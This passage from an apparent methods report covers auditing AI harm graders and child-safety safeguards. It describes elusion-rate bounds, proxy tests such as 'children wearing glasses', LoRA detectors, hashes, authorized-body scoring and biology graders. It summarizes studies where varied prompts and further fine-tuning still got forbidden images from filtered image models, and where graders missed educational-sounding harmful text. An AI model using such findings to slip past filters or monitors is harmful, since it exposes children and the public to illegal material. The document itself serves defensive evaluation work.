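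*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) found higher agreement, about 0.77, when clinicians rated chatbot conversations on a structured set of questions about suicide risk. Clinicians' different philosophies probably affect their answers to narrow questions, such as whether the chatbot described a method of suicide, less than their general ratings of quality. A structured form can also produce agreement by leaving out what the experts dispute.

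According to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), the researchers also polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who were almost evenly split. Jafari says to "preserve the disagreement" instead of averaging it. In an audit, this would mean reporting a separate elusion rate for each expert's standard. Adding experts would make their average more precise, but it might not match any expert's view of what is harmful.

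### What an audit report should disclose

An audit report needs to state how many outputs were withheld, why, and what the elusion rate could be with and without them. The number withheld is enough to calculate the width of the worst-case bounds. Knowing the reasons can narrow those bounds, as *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) shows with a study of HIV in Malawi. Some people's test results were missing because of careless record-keeping, unrelated to whether they had HIV. Treating only those results as missing at random gave tighter bounds without any assumption about the others.

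*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the range. Suppose a storage fault destroyed 15,000 of the 20,000 withheld outputs in the example regardless of their content, and the company withheld the other 5,000 because of their content. The auditor could then publish this table.

| Assumption about the withheld outputs | Elusion rate, at most |
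|---|---|
| None | 2.1% |
| The 15,000 lost to the fault resemble the readable outputs | 0.6% |
| The same, and at most 5% of the other 5,000 are harmful | 0.12% |
| All 20,000 resemble the readable outputs | 0.1% |

The second row requires only evidence that the fault was unrelated to content, which engineers can check. The third row depends on a guess about material nobody has read. A reader who doubts that guess can use 0.6% instead.

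The report should also give the estimate of *s* and how the auditor obtained it, the number of skipped items, any rule for stopping early, and each expert's results where the experts disagreed. If no outputs were withheld, the report should state that, because readers otherwise cannot tell a complete audit from one that left withheld outputs out of its count.

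## Testing with lawful proxies and automated graders

When nobody is allowed to read some of a model's outputs, a developer can test with a proxy, which is lawful or harmless material that stands in for the real material. The developer measures how a model or grader performs on the proxy, then assumes that it would perform about as well on the real material. Other researchers can repeat the measurement, but the assumption is harder to check because doing so requires the material the developer wanted to avoid.

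### Children wearing glasses

Child-safety groups recommend that developers of image generators remove pictures of children from training data that includes adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the groups' recommendations. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether this safeguard works. They could not lawfully ask a model for CSAM, so they asked for children wearing glasses. Glasses stood in for sexually explicit conduct because, like nudity, they can change how recognizable a person is and whether viewers think the person is a child.

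The experiment had four stages:

1. **Filtering.** The team compared more than 20 automated ways to find children in captioned images. The best found 94% of them in one test, but also flagged 35% of the images without children. The team used it to filter two public datasets of 2.3 million and 34.3 million images, and estimated that about 9,800 and 519,000 pictures of children remained.
2. **Training.** They trained one image generator on each full dataset and another on each filtered one. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference came from the filtering.
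3. **Attacks.** They tried to get the forbidden images from the filtered models by varying their requests and by training the models further.
4. **Rating.** They recruited 1,135 people online to rate 2,400 images. Each person saw 12 images and stated, on a seven-point scale, how confident they were that each showed a child wearing glasses. Each image received about five ratings.

A rating of "slightly confident" or higher counted as a success for the attacker. If a share *r* of images succeed, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

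1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

Creţu and colleagues reported the smallest number of attempts, *n*, that gives a 95% chance of at least one success. The filtered model trained on the smaller dataset needed 12, which implies that about 22% to 24% of its images succeeded, and the one trained on the larger dataset needed nine. Better-chosen requests reduced these numbers to nine and seven. After further training, one filtered model needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the other needed no more. They concluded that filtering gives limited protection to models that people can use only through a company's service, and none to models that anyone can download and modify.

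Filtering had a larger effect on how old the children looked. Their average apparent age rose from about seven and a half to about 15, and further training brought it back down to 10 or 11. Whether the safeguard worked therefore depends partly on what the testers count as success. The older-looking images would also be harder to grade, because the children's apparent ages are closer to the legal boundary of 18.

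The filter left thousands of pictures of children in the data, and the models could still draw children. Both findings apply directly to CSAM, because a model must be able to draw children to produce it. The figure of 12 attempts does not carry over, because explicit images might take far fewer attempts or far more.

Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that CSAM is more complex than their proxy. Their test covered only images with faces, and any visible bodies were clothed, so it did not cover body poses. They write that they "cannot confirm" that glasses are a good substitute, because generating the real material would be illegal and unethical. They also tested models rather than a harm grader, so the study gives no elusion rate.

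### Combining concepts learned separately

The glasses proxy depends on the argument that a model able to depict children and adult nudity can combine them, even if its training data contained no abuse images. If so, a developer could test the two abilities separately and infer whether the model can produce the illegal combination.

Creţu and colleagues supported part of this argument with the Pokémon Sprigatito, a cartoon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. The model could not draw the character. After the team trained it on 200 pictures of Sprigatito, 87 of 100 images showed the character wearing glasses, so the model had combined a new concept with an old one. Removing a concept from the training data can also work. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier model that could not draw people after its developers left them out of the training data.

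*Systematic Analysis of the Unintentional CSAM-Generation-Potential of Text-to-Image Models* (Göller and Steinebach, 2026) examines whether image generators produce sexual images of minors when asked for adults. According to ATHENE (2026), the German research center behind the study, the researchers generated 400,000 erotic images with six widely used generators, and every prompt explicitly asked for adults. All six produced some images that the researchers classified as showing minors, and the share reached 36%.

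Software estimated the ages, however, so the percentages include its mistakes. If the software flags a share *q* of all images, correctly flags a share *s* of those that show minors, and wrongly flags a share *f* of those that show adults, the true share of minors is

(*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Two of the detectors that Creţu and colleagues tested would imply very different true shares if each flagged 36% of images. One caught 86% of children and had a false alarm rate of 7%, which would mean a true share of about 37%. The other caught 94% and had a false alarm rate of 35%, which would mean a true share of only about 2%. Neither figure is an estimate for Göller and Steinebach's study, because they used age-estimation models on a different kind of image. To estimate the true share in their study, someone would have to check the software's labels on a sample of the images, which might be illegal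 to view.

The study also shows that using adult nudity as a proxy carries legal risk, because a tester who asks only for adults may still receive an illegal image. ATHENE warns that in Germany even unintentional possession can be an offense.

Even if the compositional argument is correct, it shows only what a model can do. It would apply to nearly every general image generator that has learned both concepts, so it cannot distinguish well-protected products from badly protected ones. A model with a safeguard that blocks only the combination could draw children and adult nudity separately in 95% of attempts at each, yet never produce the two together. The number of harmful images that reach users also depends on what people request and how many images the grader catches.

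A model that has learned two concepts may not be able to combine them. In *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues cite research showing that image generators need a critical number of training examples before they can combine concepts. They list the effect of incomplete filtering as an open problem and recommend studying it with proxy datasets.

### Examining a model without making images

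Two studies from 2026 examine LoRAs without generating any images. LoRAs are small add-on files that specialize an image generator in a subject or style. Offenders train and exchange LoRAs that produce abuse images, and the websites that host LoRAs need a lawful way to find the harmful ones.

In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute used apparent age as a proxy. They trained 300 LoRAs (small add-ons to image models) on lawful, synthetic faces of children, youths and adults, then trained a classifier to tell the LoRAs apart by their weights. Its AUROC was 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They then trained 270 LoRAs on mixtures of child and adult faces, and the classifier's confidence in the "child" label rose steadily with the share of child faces.

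This is good evidence that the software detects age, but none of the add-ons combined children with sexual content. An age detector might just as readily flag an add-on made to illustrate children's books. Africa and colleagues state that their results do not guarantee the method will work on add-ons that generate CSAM.

*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on image-generator add-ons that had been trained on CSAM. The method feeds random noise into a generator with the add-on attached, records the generator's internal activity, and stops before it produces a picture. Authorized organizations kept the add-ons, and the researchers never possessed them. The detector identified all of the CSAM-trained add-ons, but the test included few for each generator. The last column uses the exact formula given earlier for a test with no misses.

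| Image generator | CSAM add-ons tested | Missed | Miss rate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | 15% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 0 | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 0 | 4% |

The team trained the detector on some CSAM add-ons and tested it on others, so the result doesn't show whether a detector trained only on lawful material would work.

A second comparison in the study comes closer to testing a proxy. Suriyakumar and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that reads the numbers in the add-on directly. They first tested both on lawful add-ons, some made from adult pornography and some from harmless pictures. On datasets that the detectors had not seen, the simpler method did better for two of the three generators. On the CSAM add-ons it did worse for all three, with AUROC scores between 0.68 and 0.87. A team that used only the lawful test to choose a method would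 therefore have picked the worse one for two generators. The small number of CSAM add-ons may explain part of the reversal, because the simpler method needs more examples to learn from.

These methods can help a website's operators decide which files to remove, but they do not measure how often a harm grader misses illegal images in a company's own service.

### Fingerprints and text-only tests

Hashes, the digital fingerprints of known abuse images, cannot flag new AI-generated pictures. Africa and colleagues point out that even perceptual hashes, which are designed to recognize altered copies, have this limitation. An auditor who finds no matches among an image generator's passed outputs has therefore learned almost nothing about whether they include new abuse images.

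Fingerprints are more useful for auditing a grader that checks pictures users upload. An auditor can compare every upload that the grader passed against the list of fingerprints. Each match is almost certainly a miss, and nobody has to open the file to find it. The number of matches is a minimum for the number of misses, because new images don't match anything on the list. The grader may also miss new images at a different rate than known ones. If the developer trained it on known images, it probably misses a larger share of the new ones.

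Text-only tests also avoid images. A chatbot's output is text, so these tests can examine it directly. For an image generator, a developer can disconnect the generator and send written requests to the filter that screens prompts. This measures how well the filter recognizes a bad request, but not whether the image grader would catch a bad picture produced by an innocent-looking request. Kale and colleagues add that test prompts may not resemble what offenders write, and that no public benchmark exists for comparing these filters.

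### Scores from an authorized body

A developer can also give its grader to an organization that is legally allowed to hold abuse images. The organization runs the grader on images its own staff have labeled and returns only the number of images caught and missed in each category, so nobody at the developer sees them. The study by Suriyakumar and colleagues used a similar arrangement for add-ons.

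Unlike a proxy, this test measures the miss rate on real illegal material. The developer can combine that rate with its own records to estimate the misses in its service. If the grader has caught *C* illegal images in real use and misses a share *m* of such images, the expected number of misses is

*C* × *m* / (1 − *m*)

Suppose the grader has caught 950 illegal images, and the authorized body finds a miss rate of 5%. The grader has then probably missed about 50. Dividing 50 by the number of outputs the grader passed gives an estimate of the elusion rate for this material without anyone reviewing those outputs.

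The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the organization's collection matches what users generate. If the grader misses 40% of the images that users actually make, the same 950 catches would mean about 630 misses. Testing on a collection of older photographs could easily produce this kind of gap between the measured and actual miss rates. Kale and colleagues warn that fixed test sets soon become outdated because offenders develop new strategies.

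The developer also can't look at the errors to learn what went wrong. If it submits many versions and keeps whichever scores best, it may end up with a grader tuned to that collection. The authorized body could prevent this by limiting the number of submissions and reserving some images for a final test.

### RAND's automated grader for biology

In biology and chemistry, the law seldom stops qualified people from reading an output, so an automated grader mainly saves experts' time. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this approach at RAND in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*. They had 11 language models answer questions about biology and write step-by-step instructions for common laboratory techniques. People could use these techniques to create proxies, which are harmless stand-ins for biological threats.

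An AI grader scored the models' responses using rubrics the researchers wrote. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both now several generations old, received the highest scores. In preliminary checks, the grader matched human experts using the same rubrics. Persaud and colleagues concluded that automated grading may be feasible, but that a more rigorous study of its accuracy is needed to confirm this.

Rubrics that properly assessed the order of steps and the clarity of instructions proved difficult to design. Both matter for judging how dangerous the instructions are. Under a rubric that only checks whether each necessary step is present, instructions can get full marks even if the steps are in an order that would never work.

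A rubric also has to fit the question. The RAND team knew in advance what each model would write about, as a developer does with a pre-release test set. In an audit of real use, the grader has no rubric written for the user's question and must first notice that an answer is dangerous. Matching experts with a prepared rubric is therefore weak evidence that a grader would match them in such an audit.

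More recent results suggest that the second task is much harder. The grader in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* missed about half of the harmful cases. The missed cases mostly read like educational material, as a hazardous biology answer probably would. The study covered general categories of harm, so its miss rate may not apply to biology, but the result is still a reason to have experts check a grader on ordinary, unprompted biology answers before relying on it.

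### Why a grader cannot vouch for unread outputs

Developers can check a grader only on the outputs that people can read. Using good results on those outputs to justify trusting its labels on the rest is circular, because it assumes the grader works equally well on both.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 harmful outputs, but reviewers are allowed to read only 800 of them. They find that the grader missed 40 of these, or 5%. If it also missed 5% of the 200 withheld outputs, it missed 50 in total. If it missed all 200, it missed 240 in total, or 24%. As with the worst-case bounds for the elusion rate, checking the 800 more carefully would not narrow this range. Adding a second grader would not help either, because nobody has checked it on the withheld outputs.

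The developer can still learn something by testing the grader on lawful material that increasingly resembles the withheld outputs, much as Africa and colleagues did with their mixtures of faces. If the miss rate rises from 2% to 4% to 9% as the resemblance increases, it is probably higher still for the withheld outputs. If it stays at 2%, the developer has some reason for confidence, though the grader remains untested on the withheld outputs themselves.

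Graders can also help authorized reviewers choose what to read first. They still need to read a random sample of the outputs that the grader passed, because the harmful outputs it most underrates will be ranked low.

### How to validate a proxy

An authorized team could test whether a proxy works by running the same graders on the proxy and the target. For example, it could run several graders on 300 proxy images that they should flag and on 300 illegal images, with human labels for both sets. The table shows invented results.

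| Grader | Misses on the proxy | Misses on illegal images |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 6% |
| B | 5% | 14% |
| C | 9% | 28% |

This proxy makes every grader look about three times better than it is, but it ranks them correctly. Another developer could still use it by multiplying their own result by three. If grader A had missed the most illegal images instead, developers relying on the proxy would choose the wrong grader.

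A study of one grader would not be enough, because it could not show whether that grader's ratio holds for others. Even with ten graders, if the correlation between their proxy and target miss rates were 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.95. Each miss rate also has sampling error, since 18 misses in 300 images are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 9%. It is therefore easier to show that a proxy is bad with a small study than to show that it is good.

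The team would need to decide beforehand how close the results must be for the proxy to pass. It should also include the kinds of image the proxy leaves out, such as those without faces, because an average could hide a complete failure on one kind. It could publish the miss rates without releasing any images.

In biology, a developer can often run this kind of study without special permission. Its experts could grade answers about harmless and hazardous techniques, then compare the automated grader's errors on each. Either way, someone would have to repeat the study as models change. Once a proxy becomes a standard test, developers may also start training their graders on it, which would improve their scores without necessarily making the graders better at catching the real material.
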